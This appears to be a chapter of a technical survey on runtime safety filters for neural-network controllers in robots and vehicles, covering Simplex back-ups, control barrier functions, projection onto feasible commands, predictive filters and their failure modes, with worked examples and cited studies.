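The side zones are a weakness in the design. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so the researchers kept these zones narrow to avoid constant stops, and justified this partly by the network's 1 m/s limit. The safety of the side zones therefore depends on the component that the architecture is designed not to rely on, and the simulated attack removed that limit. One successful run is weak evidence that the zones are wide enough without it.

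### The cost of stopping too often

A back-up can satisfy every safety requirement and still make a machine useless. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this problem in Perception Simplex, an earlier design for self-driving cars. Perception Simplex adds a separate, verifiable obstacle detector to the driving network. The detector's algorithm is guaranteed to find any obstacle at distance x that is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Because small obstacles become detectable only at close range, this rule also determines the top speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the detector finds a critical obstacle that the network has missed, the car stops completely.

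The detector has no lane information, so it can stop the car for something parked beside the road. Synergistic Simplex gives the safety software the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The car then brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further away.

Bansal and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator. They recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle in place, to simulate the network failing to detect it. They ran each combination ten times, and a run ended when emergency braking had stopped the car.

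| | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time of completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| With lane information | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Nothing collided with the obstacle in the next lane, so every stop there was unnecessary. Lane information prevented most of these stops. The completed routes still took about 50% longer than the network's own, partly because the network drove faster than the speed at which the detector can guarantee a stop.

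A further change lets the model retry. When a raw output breaks a safety constraint, the safety software sends that constraint to the model and requests a new command. It switches to the back-up only if the new command fails the same check. The driving network in the first simulator couldn't accept constraints, so the researchers tested this separately with a different planner, which completed 29 of 39 runs past an obstacle in its lane. They report no runs of that planner without the retry, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

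The lane information has a price, since the safety software now relies on something a neural network produced. The proof assumes that the lane estimate is right, that the sensors work and that obstacles don't move. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car with a wrong lane estimate is in danger anyway, just as a car with broken brakes is. They also work out what happens when the network gets both the lanes and the obstacle wrong. Write f₁ for the chance that the lane error alone causes an unsafe plan, f₂ for the chance that the missed obstacle does, and f₃ for the chance that the lane error misleads the safety software. The chances of an unsafe plan are then

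- f₁ with Perception Simplex,
- f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with lane information added, and
- f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) with no safety software.

If f₁ and f₃ are 0.5 and f₂ is 0.8, for example, these come to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. How much this matters depends on how often both errors occur together. The proof requires lane detection and obstacle detection to be independent, but only in the sense that neither feeds into the other. Both use the same sensor data, and in the tested car one network does both, so low sun could plausibly cause errors in both at once.

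### A back-up in the wrong situation

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the victim into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi braked hard but struck the pedestrian too. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. According to the recall report Cruise filed with the US road safety regulator the following month, the car's collision detection software had classed the impact as a side collision, and the car was programmed to move out of traffic after a side collision. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a crash like this one.

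Pulling over is a sensible back-up after a scrape in a busy lane, where a stationary car could cause a second crash, but it is about the worst thing to do when a person is under the car. Like full braking in the wall example, the manoeuvre is safe from some states and not from others, and the software wrongly judged that the car was in a state from which pulling over was safe. Calling pulling over or stopping a "minimal risk" manoeuvre obscures this dependence on the situation.

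A filter should therefore also check the back-up controller's commands. But this helps only if the sensors can detect the hazard, and they can easily miss someone under a car. When the filter can't distinguish between two situations, the safer policy is to choose a response that is acceptable in both. If someone may be under the car after a collision, that generally means keeping the car stopped, even at some risk from other traffic.

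### Choosing among several back-ups

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, make that policy precise for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of a given path. Whether a back-up could bring the robot back depended on its distance from the path, its heading and how sharply the path bent. Before the robot ran, the researchers computed a separate safe region for each narrow range of bends. During the run, the monitor estimated which bends lay ahead and counted a back-up as usable only if the robot's state was in the safe region for all of them.

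Two versions of the same path-following controller served as back-ups. The slower one (target speed 1 m/s) can recover from more states, while the faster one (1.5 m/s) gets the robot back to the path sooner. The monitor predicts the state that the raw output would lead to and checks whether either back-up could recover from there. If at least one could, the robot executes the raw output, and the monitor stores which back-up passed the check. If neither could, the stored back-up takes over. During the recovery, the monitor may switch from the slower back-up to the faster one as soon as the faster one is safe, but never back, so the two can't alternate.

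In a simulation that used the same equations as the safety analysis, the researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds at a time. The robot stayed within the limit in all 1,000 runs of each design. Adding a second back-up gave the main controller only a little more freedom. With both back-ups, the robot was on average 44 centimetres off the path when one took over, compared with 41 with the slower back-up alone and 39 with the faster one alone.

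The results on the real robot were much less favorable. The following table totals its runs on circles of three sizes. "Prediction time" is how far ahead the monitor predicted, assuming the raw output continued unchanged.

| Prediction time | Slower back-up only | Faster back-up only | Both back-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one step) | 10 violations in 16 interventions | 9 in 20 | 8 in 12 |
| 0.25 s | 13 in 24 | 14 in 18 | 9 in 16 |
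| 0.5 s | 0 in 41 | 0 in 45 | 3 in 43 |
| 0.75 s | 0 in 25 | 0 in 21 | 0 in 24 |

One-step prediction had been flawless in simulation, but with it the real robot strayed up to 11 metres from its path, when the limit was 1 metre. The safety analysis had left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. Predicting further ahead compensated for these omissions because the monitor switched earlier. But the researchers found the necessary prediction time by trial, so the proof no longer guarantees the real robot's safety.

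Adding a back-up can introduce new failures. In the half-second row, each back-up alone kept the robot within the limit, but the two together failed three times. Jäger and colleagues traced the failure on one of the circles to switching directly to the faster back-up. The numbers are small, and a slightly longer prediction prevented the problem. Still, every extra back-up adds another safe region that has to be correct and another switch that may not have been tested on the real machine.

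In the next test, the prediction time was 0.6 seconds and a neural network trained to copy a human driver steered the robot along an urban track. Over three runs, the network needed about one brief intervention per run, and the robot never strayed more than 41 centimetres.

### Handing control back

Handing control back as soon as the raw output is safe again can cause rapid switching between the model and the back-up, which engineers call chattering. Suppose the model in the car example keeps outputting +3 while the back-up brakes. Full braking preserves the margin of 38 centimetres, and as the car slows, an acceleration of +3 uses up less of it. After 1.7 seconds the car is moving at 1.8 m/s, 70 centimetres from the wall, and the monitor accepts a +3. At the next step the back-up has to brake again, and after four steps of braking the monitor accepts another +3. Every command is safe, but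 the car lurches between full acceleration and full braking right in front of the wall, which wears out the actuators and is unpleasant for passengers.

The usual solution is hysteresis, a stricter condition for handing control back than for taking it away. Nesti and colleagues' back-up takes over the pendulum when xᵀPx reaches 1, but the network resumes control only when that value falls below 0.1, a threshold the researchers chose by experiment. Because the expression is quadratic, the back-up has to bring the pole to within about a third of the distance from upright to the boundary where it takes over. A designer can also require the back-up to stay in control for a minimum time, which is simpler but keeps the better controller out of use even after a quick recovery.

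Hysteresis works on the pendulum because its back-up actively improves the situation, but a back-up that only stops the machine does not improve it. Full braking never increases the car's margin, so if the monitor hands control back only when the margin reaches 2 metres, the car will stand in front of the wall until something else resolves the situation, such as the obstacle moving away, a separate rule that allows the car to reverse, or a person intervening. The rover's final stop waits for a human operator partly for this reason. Hysteresis also does not repair the model. If the fault persists, the machine still alternates between the two controllers, only more slowly, so a sensible design stops handing control back after a few attempts.

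Switching also makes the command jump, from +3 to −5 m/s² in the car's case. If the actuators can't change that fast, the calculation of the last safe moment to switch should include the time they need. Some jumps are unnecessary, however. Many controllers add up past errors and include the total in their command, and an idle back-up may keep adding while it has no control over the machine. Suppose a cruise controller multiplies its accumulated speed error by 0.1, and the car has been driving 0.5 m/s below the back-up's target for 20 seconds. The back-up would then start with an unwanted extra 1 m/s² of acceleration. Engineers prevent this by resetting the total at the switch, so that the back-up's first command matches the last executed one. An emergency brake is an exception because the car needs the sudden change to stop in time.

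Another way to smooth the change is to blend the two commands, executing

u = (1 − σ)·u_model + σ·u_back-up,

where σ rises from 0 to 1 as the machine approaches danger. Jäger and colleagues warn that such blends are hard to verify, because two sensible commands can cancel out. If the model steers left around a tree and the back-up steers right around it, an equal blend drives straight into the tree.

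## Moving the output to the nearest feasible command

Moving the output to the nearest feasible command can keep the safe part of the output, whereas switching to a back-up controller discards all of it. Suppose a drone's model outputs a velocity of 3 m/s forward and 1 m/s to the right while a wall is directly ahead. A back-up controller might make the drone hover. Moving to the nearest feasible command removes only the forward part, so the drone continues to the right at 1 m/s.

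Maruyama's snapping rule minimises the distance ‖z − u‖ between the executed command z and the raw output u. This is usually the straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the square root of the summed squared differences.

### Formulas for the nearest command

If each command has its own fixed range, F is a box, and the nearest point comes from clipping each command separately:

zᵢ = min(upperᵢ, max(lowerᵢ, uᵢ)).

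If F has a single linear limit, a·z ≤ b, the nearest point is

z = u − max(0, a·u − b) · a/‖a‖².

Here a·u − b is the amount by which the output exceeds the limit. The formula moves the output back at right angles to the boundary, or leaves it unchanged if it is already feasible.

For example, two motors that share a power supply might have a limit of 2 on the sum of their commands. The output (3, 1) exceeds the limit by 2, so the formula subtracts 1 from each command, which gives (2, 0). The output (4, 2) exceeds the limit by 4, so the formula subtracts 2 from each command, which also gives (2, 0).

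Most machines have both kinds of limit, and applying the two formulas one after the other can fail in either order. If the output is (5, 1) and each motor accepts commands from 0 to 5, the linear formula gives (3, −1) and clipping then gives (3, 0), whose sum of 3 exceeds the limit of 2. If each motor instead accepts commands from −3 to 3, clipping first gives (3, 1) and the linear formula then gives (2, 0). That command is feasible, but (3, −1) is also feasible and is closer to the original output.

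Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give an exact method for one linear limit plus a box. Each command first shifts by an amount proportional to a single number λ and is then clipped to its range:

zᵢ = clip(uᵢ − λaᵢ/wᵢ),

where wᵢ is a weight, equal to 1 for ordinary distance. The answer uses the smallest λ ≥ 0 that satisfies the linear limit. With ranges of 0 to 5, the output (5, 1) needs λ = 3. The second motor stops at 0 after giving up 1, the first gives up the full 3, and the result is (2, 0). If the raw output starts inside the box, the method needs at most as many passes as there are actuators. Rate limits fit in as well, because they only narrow each range around the last executed command.

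### What counts as near

The nearest command depends on how the designer measures distance. If squared error in the first motor's command counts ten times as much as in the second's, snapping the output (3, 1) minimises 10(z₁ − 3)² + (z₂ − 1)². The first motor's command then takes only one eleventh of the total reduction, and the result is about (2.82, −0.82) instead of the (2, 0) obtained with equal weights. Under the same unequal weights, (4, 2) becomes about (3.64, −1.64), so the two outputs no longer map to the same command.

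If the designer doesn't choose weights for the commands, their units determine the weights. For example, if one command is a steering angle and the other an acceleration, switching the angle from radians to degrees multiplies its squared errors by about 3,300. The filter will then make large changes to the acceleration to avoid small changes to the steering.

Straight-line distance also ignores direction. Suppose the output (4, 2) gives a robot's forward and sideways velocities, and neither may exceed 2. Clipping gives (2, 2), which changes the heading from 27 degrees to 45. Scaling the whole output down to (2, 1) halves the speed and keeps the heading. The clipped command is nearer to the original (a distance of 2 against 2.24), but a robot following a narrow path would do better with scaling. Scaling works only if smaller commands are safer. In the braking example, scaling an acceleration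 of +3 towards zero can at most reach coasting, which is infeasible after the first step at +3.

As *FAITH* (2026) points out, the smallest change to the present command is not the one that reduces task performance least. *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (Lin and Xu, 2026) weights changes to the command using the task's value function, which estimates the long-run reward of each command in each state. Around its best command, this function often looks like an upside-down bowl, and its curvature in each direction shows how fast the reward falls when the command moves that way. The filter gives larger weights to the steeper directions.

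Suppose the reward lost by executing z instead of (3, 1) is ½[10(z₁ − 3)² + (z₂ − 1)²]. Ordinary snapping to (2, 0) loses 5.5, while weighted snapping loses 1.8. Lin and Xu prove that weighted snapping finds the best feasible command when the loss is exactly quadratic, as it is here. In general, they can only bound the loss. A learned value function may not have a suitable shape, so their training method adds terms that push it towards one. Bad weights cannot make the filter unsafe, because the executed command is in the feasible set whichever distance is used.

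### Control barrier functions

On a moving machine the feasible set changes at every step. The most common way to describe it for snapping is a control barrier function, a function h of the machine's state that is positive inside a safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. A machine far from the boundary may approach it quickly. As h shrinks, so does the permitted speed of approach, and at h = 0 the machine may not go any further. If the condition always holds, h never drops below h(0)·e^(−γt), so it never becomes negative. (The general theory allows other increasing functions in place of γh.)

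For many machines the equations of motion have the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where the command u enters linearly. By the chain rule,

dh/dt = ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u.

Everything here except u is known at the moment of the check, so the barrier condition is one linear limit on the command. At each step the filter therefore solves

minimise ‖u − u_raw‖² subject to ∇h·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γh(x), with u within the actuator limits.

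This is a quadratic program, a problem with a squared objective and linear limits. Without actuator limits, the earlier formula for one linear limit solves it directly.

For the braking car, distance to the wall would be a useless barrier function. Its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the acceleration, so the condition says nothing about the command. The margin m = d − v²/10 works. Its rate of change is −(v/5)(a + 5), and the condition becomes

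a ≤ 5γm/v − 5.

Full braking at −5 satisfies this constraint whenever the margin is not negative, so the program always has a solution. At the starting point, with 2 metres of margin at 10 m/s, the upper limit on a is γ − 5. With γ = 2, the car must immediately brake at 3 m/s². With γ = 5 it may coast, and with γ = 8 or more every command in its range is allowed. A larger γ makes the filter intervene later and brake harder.

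### Snapping and full braking compared

At the second step of the braking example (10.3 m/s, 10.985 metres from the wall), snapping turns the model's +3 into −3.15, the edge of the feasible set, where the back-up would command −5. (The barrier condition with γ = 10 gives almost the same answer, −3.17.)

| Command for this step | Speed afterwards (m/s) | Distance to wall (m) | Stopping distance (m) | Margin (m) |
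|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapping, −3.15 | 9.99 | 9.97 | 9.97 | 0 |
| Back-up, −5 | 9.80 | 9.98 | 9.60 | 0.38 |

Snapping benefits the passengers very little. It brakes more gently for a tenth of a second but uses up the whole margin, so −5 is then the only feasible command until the car has almost stopped. If the brakes deliver 4.9 m/s² instead of 5, a car that braked fully at once still stops 16 centimetres short of the wall, while the car that snapped hits it at 1.4 m/s. Snapping to the edge of the feasible set makes sense only if the edge already allows for errors in the model of the machine, or if γ is small enough to keep the car away from the edge.

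Snapping to the nearest feasible command prevents the lurching in front of the wall caused by returning control too soon, because control never passes to a fallback. It helps more when a command has several parts, because it can keep the feasible ones, as with the drone that keeps moving sideways.

The car's safe set could also be written as a formula. When no formula is available, designers can build a barrier function from a back-up controller by simulating the back-up from the present state and taking the smallest margin along the simulated path. The back-up's own command always satisfies the resulting conditions, so the filter always has a feasible command, even with actuator limits. However, the filter must also compute how the entire simulated path would shift with the present state, which requires solving n + n² differential equations at every step for a machine with n state variables.

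van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, reduce this to 3n, or from 72 to 24 for an aircraft model with eight variables. Their filter searches only the line between the raw output and the back-up's command and uses the smallest share of the back-up that satisfies the conditions, which a formula supplies. In simulation, an earlier method that set the share with a hand-tuned curve made the aircraft roll back and forth along the edge of its permitted airspace. The calculated share let it glide along the edge smoothly. The filter gives up any better command that lies off the line.

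Engineers often call snapping "minimally invasive", but it makes the smallest change to the command only for a given feasible set. Kim and colleagues compared a snapping filter with two switching filters in a simulated hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at twice the robot's top speed. The only refuge on the way to the goal was a pocket in the side wall, and the back-up controller steered the robot there.

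| Filter | Time the model's command passed unchanged | Reached the goal | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapping | 28.8% | No | 10.3 ms |
| Switching, with a check one step ahead | 55.3% | No | 1.3 ms |
| Switching, with a search for the latest safe moment | 87.5% | Yes | 10.9 ms, or 1.3 ms in parallel |

The snapping filter and the simpler switching filter accept a command only if the robot can retreat now or one step later, so they kept sending it back to the pocket. The third filter checks whether the robot can follow its model for up to ten seconds and then reach safety. The results are averages over five runs and measure how often a filter changes a command, not by how much. Still, the snapping filter's feasible set, not its distance measure, kept the robot from ever reaching its goal.

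### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter combines snapping with the stored escape plans from the previous section, so it needs no fixed back-up manoeuvre. Among all command sequences that lead to safety, it picks the one whose first command is closest to the raw output. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, introduced the method for machines with linear equations of motion. Leaving out disturbances, the filter solves

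minimise ‖u₀ − u_raw‖ over u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1},

subject to three conditions: the predicted states follow the equations of motion, every state and command stays within its limits, and the last state lies in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. The filter then works as follows.

1. If the search finds a plan, execute its first command and store the rest.
2. If it finds none, execute the next command of the last stored plan.
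3. If the stored plan has run out, the machine has reached the terminal set, so hand over to the controller for that set.

For the car, the terminal set consists of the states in which it is stopped. At the second step, the filter finds a plan that begins with −3.15 and continues with two seconds of full braking. It executes only the −3.15 and searches again a tenth of a second later. The number of steps N must be large enough for the car to stop within the plan, since it loses at most 0.5 m/s per step. Stopping from 10.3 m/s takes 21 steps, and with N = 15 the filter cannot find a plan above 7.5 m/s, even on an empty road.

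A search can succeed at one step and fail at the next, because it may be unable to find a new plan from the terminal set, where each plan must end, even if that set is safe. Designers can prevent this by choosing a terminal set in which the machine can stay, such as standstill. Removing the first command from the previous plan and adding one more step of standstill at the end then gives a valid plan for the next step.

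Real machines also drift from their predicted paths. The linear filter adds a feedback term that steers the machine back towards the plan, calculates the largest deviation that bounded disturbances can cause, and tightens every limit by that amount. If the car could end up 10 centimetres from its predicted position, each plan would have to stop at least 10 centimetres short of the wall. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) extended the method to nonlinear machines, using a dynamics model learned from data. Its allowance for deviation grows with each predicted step and covers the true path only with a chosen probability. When the full search fails, this version searches again with a shorter horizon, so the model's output still has some influence during the escape.

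### When no command is feasible

The output can't be moved to the nearest feasible command if no command is feasible. This happens when the safety condition requires more than the actuators can deliver. For linear systems, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, show how to certify in advance a region of states in which the filter's optimization problem has a solution.

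When the constraints are one linear limit and a fixed range for each command, a filter can check at run time whether any feasible command exists by computing a single sum. Autenrieb and colleagues set each command to the end of its range that helps most to meet the limit, then check whether the limit holds. For example, if each of the two motors must run at 1.5 or more, the smallest possible sum is 3, so no pair of commands can add up to 2.

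An unexpected change can still leave no feasible command. If the car meets ice at the second step and can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 13.3 metres to stop but has 10.985 metres. The rule "execute the nearest feasible command" then yields no command, and *FAITH* notes that the rule does not identify the least harmful command either. For the car, the least harmful command is plainly full braking, which lowers the speed of the crash. For a vehicle that could also swerve, the designer has to decide beforehand which harm is worse.

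*Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) handles an infeasible program by replacing the model's output as the reference point with the command a known safe controller would give. The machine stays close enough to that command for the safe controller's guarantee to still hold. This works when the filter's worst-case conditions were too strict, but it can't help a car on ice that has no safe controller left.

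### When the solver is late

Solving a quadratic program usually takes well under a millisecond, but a control loop must allow for the slowest case. General solvers refine an answer until its error falls below a tolerance, and the number of iterations varies. If the answer is late, the machine has no new command, and *EIQP* (2025) warns that it then runs without feedback. The paper presents a solver that is certified to either return a solution or detect that none exists within a fixed time limit.

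Formulas find the nearest feasible command faster than solvers do, but the average speedup overstates the benefit because the slowest step determines whether the control loop meets its deadline. In an example with two obstacles, the formula-based filter in *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (2026) was about 39 times faster than a standard solver on average (17 microseconds per step against 658), but only about 5 times faster when comparing their slowest steps (3.8 milliseconds against 20.1).

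The same example shows why several limits are harder to handle than one. Fixing one violation can also fix another, so a formula that corrects for every broken limit may move the output too far. In the example, the result was feasible but was not the nearest feasible point. The filter detects this from the sign of a number in the calculation and switches to a slower exact search.

A neural network can also speed up the solver by supplying a starting guess. *Neural Network-based Universal Formulas for Control* (Mestres, Cortés and Sontag, 2025) does this for a related problem, in which the command must satisfy many linear limits and vary smoothly. The network's output may violate the limits, but an optimiser can start from it and finish sooner. A poor guess may slow the solver, but it doesn't make the command unsafe, provided that the filter checks the final answer.

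Because computers round, a command that slightly breaks a limit can pass that last check if the check is an ordinary comparison. Autenrieb and colleagues compute a lower bound on the remaining slack that allows for every rounding error, and accept a command only if the bound is not negative. Their filter returns a command that is certainly feasible, a proof that none exists, or a report that the case is unresolved. They bound the number of steps in the calculation, but the time per step still depends on the hardware.

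A filter should treat an unresolved or late answer like an infeasible one and use a fallback that was ready before the calculation started. A predictive filter has this fallback in its stored plan, but a filter built on a barrier function needs a separate back-up controller. This weakens the claim that moving the output to the nearest feasible command makes a back-up controller unnecessary.

### Chattering at the boundary

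Moving each output to the nearest feasible command can make the commands chatter, or change rapidly back and forth, even though the system never switches controllers. This happens when the filter pushes the machine back from a limit and the model then steers it there again. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) warns that these rapid changes can themselves cause a violation, and proposes that the filter predict further ahead.

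One cause is that the theory assumes the barrier condition is checked continuously, while a computer checks it once per step. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) stresses that such a filter certifies a command only for the instant of the check. With the car at 10 m/s, 1.6 metres of margin and γ = 10, the barrier condition allows accelerations up to +3. But holding +3 for a tenth of a second uses up 1.624 metres of margin, so the car will overrun the wall by 2.4 centimetres.

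A worse gap occurs where the command has no immediate effect on the barrier function. Suppose a cart has position x and speed v, its command is the acceleration a, and the designer has chosen h = 1 − x² − v². Then dh/dt = −2v(x + a). A cart at rest at x = 1 is on the boundary of the safe set, and dh/dt is zero whatever the value of a, so the filter passes any command. An acceleration of 3 m/s² moves the cart out of the safe set within the step, to h = −0.12, and the filter has to push it back at the next step.

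Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024), in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions*, analyse this failure and note that designers frequently overlook it. They combine several barrier functions, chosen so that at least one always influences the command, and calculate how short the time step must be. On a real quadrotor, a filter with one barrier function chattered and let the quadrotor leave the safe set, while the filter with several kept it inside.

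### Getting stuck

A filter can also keep a robot safe but leave it stuck short of its goal. Suppose the robot's command is its velocity, and its model always steers straight toward a goal at the origin, at a speed equal to the distance. A long flat wall along x = 4 blocks the way, and the robot touches its far side at (4, 2). The model outputs (−4, −2). The filter removes the −4, which points into the wall, and leaves (0, −2). The robot slides along the wall until it is directly opposite the goal, at (4, 0). There the model outputs (−4, 0), the filter cancels all of it, and the robot stops. If something nudges it along the wall, it slides back.

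The robot is less likely to get stuck at a round obstacle. With a pillar of radius 1 centred on (3, 0), it also gets stuck at (4, 0), but only if it arrives exactly on the line to the goal. If it arrives one degree off that line, it moves round to the side of the pillar in about 1.6 seconds.

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact condition for such points, which lie on the boundary of the safe set, where the motion the model commands and the filter's correction cancel out. For machines with two state variables and a bounded unsafe region, the number of these points is always odd, so there is at least one. Some hold the machine, as the flat wall does, and others release it, as the pillar does. For one obstacle shape, the paper shows that a trap exists for every model that would otherwise reach the goal. Filters can also send a machine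 round in endless loops or ever further away, though suitable settings prevent both in many cases.

The position of a stuck point does not depend on γ or on which barrier function describes the safe set. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a method that predicts how long a machine will be stuck and adjusts the barrier condition during operation to reduce that time. With a single barrier function, such adjustments can change whether the machine reaches a stuck point, but they can't remove the point. *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (2024) criticises another remedy because it alters the safety condition itself, which can let a machine stuck on the boundary leave the safe set.

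Better remedies change the robot's route. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, attribute both oscillation and getting stuck to intervening only at the last moment. Their filter checks several steps ahead. If it predicts an unsafe command, it simulates how the task would continue with its own corrections included, and picks the command that does best in that simulation. In small grid worlds, looking even a few steps ahead was often enough to find the best path. Getting around a long wall would require looking further ahead, or a separate planner that takes over when the robot stops making progress.

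### When a nearby command has a different effect

Snapping relies on the assumption that a command close to the model's output will have roughly the same effect. This assumption can fail completely at a road crossing. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, 20 metres from the crossing, and must travel 25 metres to clear it. A lorry will block the crossing from 2 to 4 seconds from now. If the car holds a constant acceleration of at least 2.5 m/s², it clears the crossing by the time the lorry arrives. If it brakes at 2.5 m/s² or harder, it does not enter until the lorry has gone. The car's acceleration can range from −5 to 3 m/s², so the feasible values are −5 to −2.5 m/s² and 2.5 to 3 m/s².

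An output of 0 is equally near the manoeuvres at −2.5 and +2.5, and would bring the car to the crossing at the same moment as the lorry. Close to 0, sensor noise can determine which manoeuvre the filter picks, since the filter moves an output of 0.01 to hard acceleration and −0.01 to hard braking. If the filter switches between them at every step, the commands average roughly 0 and the car hits the lorry.

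This problem arises when the feasible set is non-convex, meaning that a straight line between two feasible commands can leave the set. The formulas and quadratic programs above all assume convex sets. A designer can split the set into convex pieces, find the nearest point in each, and keep to one piece until the manoeuvre is over. If a neural network defines what is safe, the set may have no usable formula. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) instead samples 100 or 200 candidate commands and executes the one nearest to the raw output among those that pass the safety test. If none passes, the filter executes the average command of a controller trained for safety, which may also fail the test.

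Even in a convex set, choosing the nearest command can make a task fail. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) compared two filters on robot arms controlled by diffusion policies, models that learn from human demonstrations and generate a short series of movements at a time. One filter used a barrier function to choose the nearest command, and the other kept the arm on its intended path and only slowed or stopped it. In three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, the arm succeeded in 4% of runs with the nearest-command filter and 69% with the path-keeping filter. With the path-keeping filter's safety stops turned off, it succeeded in 70%. On a real arm sorting blocks next to a person, the success rate was 43% with the nearest-command filter and 80% with the path-keeping filter.

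The nearest-command filter pushed the arm sideways, away from the obstacle, into positions that did not occur in the demonstrations. The model had never learned what to do there and often failed to recover. A full stop changes the command much more, but it leaves the arm in a position that the demonstrations cover. Similarly, scaling the command (4, 2) to (2, 1) changes it slightly more than clipping it to (2, 2), but keeps its direction. A full stop is the extreme case of scaling, where the command is reduced to zero.

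The gap may be smaller elsewhere, because Römer and colleagues tested their own design against one version of the alternative and deliberately gave the model no speed information, so that moving slowly would not make its inputs differ from its training data. Their filter also depends on obstacles moving away. If someone leaves a box in the arm's path, the arm stops in front of it and stays there.

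## Building the limits into the model's last layer

The methods described so far correct a command after the model has produced it. Engineers can instead end the network with a fixed calculation whose result is always feasible. The network trains with this calculation in place, so it learns to produce good commands within the limits.

### Maruyama's transformation

Maruyama's 2018 paper proposes a calculation of this kind.

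1. Squash each network output into a fixed range, for example with the hyperbolic tangent, so that the result y lies in a box.
2. Choose a pivot p, a point inside the feasible set F.
3. Draw the ray from p through y. If the ray leaves the box at distance r_box and leaves F at distance r_F, execute p + (r_F/r_box)(y − p).

The last step shrinks each ray until the edge of the box lands on the edge of F, so every point of the box ends up in F.

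Suppose two commands each range from −1 to 1, so the box is a square, and their absolute values may sum to at most 1, so F is a diamond. With the pivot at the centre, the ratio r_F/r_box for a point (a, b) is max(|a|, |b|)/(|a| + |b|).

| Squashed output | Already feasible? | Ratio | Executed command |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.4) | No | 2/3 | (0.53, 0.27) |
| (0.9, 0.45) | No | 2/3 | (0.6, 0.3) |
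| (0.3, 0.3) | Yes | 1/2 | (0.15, 0.15) |

The outputs (0.8, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.45) lie on the same ray. A rule that pulled infeasible points back along the ray to the edge of the diamond would turn both into (0.67, 0.33), but the transformation gives them different commands. In exact arithmetic, no two outputs give the same command, so an engineer can work back from the executed command to what the network proposed. But the squashing step uses the hyperbolic tangent, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1 for any number above about 9, so outputs of 10 and 600 become the same command.

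The transformation also changes commands that needed no correction, such as (0.3, 0.3), so adding it to an already trained network would spoil good commands. A network trained with the transformation learns to compensate, and outputs (0.6, 0.6) when the right command is (0.3, 0.3).

The transformation requires a region that every ray from the pivot leaves only once. Any convex region qualifies, but the feasible accelerations at the road crossing do not, because they form two separate ranges. With a pivot in the braking range, the model could never make the car accelerate.

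The pivot must also stay inside F as F changes. In the braking example, the full range of accelerations, −5 to +3 m/s², is feasible at one step, but only −5 to −3.15 m/s² is feasible at the next. With the pivot at −4 m/s², a squashed output of 0 produces coasting at the first step and braking at 3.5 m/s² at the next. The network therefore has to learn how the limits depend on the state, or receive the limits as an extra input.

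Finding a pivot can be difficult. *Safe and Efficient Model Predictive Control Using Neural Networks* (2022) uses a similar transformation, the gauge map, for a network that outputs a whole sequence of future commands. To find an interior point for machines with linear equations of motion, it chooses, one step at a time, the command that stays furthest from breaking any limit. Together, these commands form an interior point of the much larger set of feasible sequences.

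### Choosing among allowed options

If a model picks from a list of options, a designer can remove the forbidden ones. The model gives each option i a score sᵢ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, exp(sᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). Action masking sets the score of each forbidden option to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero.

Suppose a drone's network scores "forward" at 3, "left" and "right" at 1 each and "hover" at 0. Without a mask, the drone flies forward 76% of the time. If a wall is ahead and the mask removes "forward", the probabilities become 42% each for left and right and 16% for hovering. The ratios between the remaining probabilities don't change.

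Masking works with a region of any shape, but the software must test every option at every step. This is impractical for most continuous commands. For example, dividing each of a robot arm's six joint commands into ten values gives a million combinations to test. The mask must also leave at least one option, because if it removes them all, softmax divides zero by zero and returns NaN.

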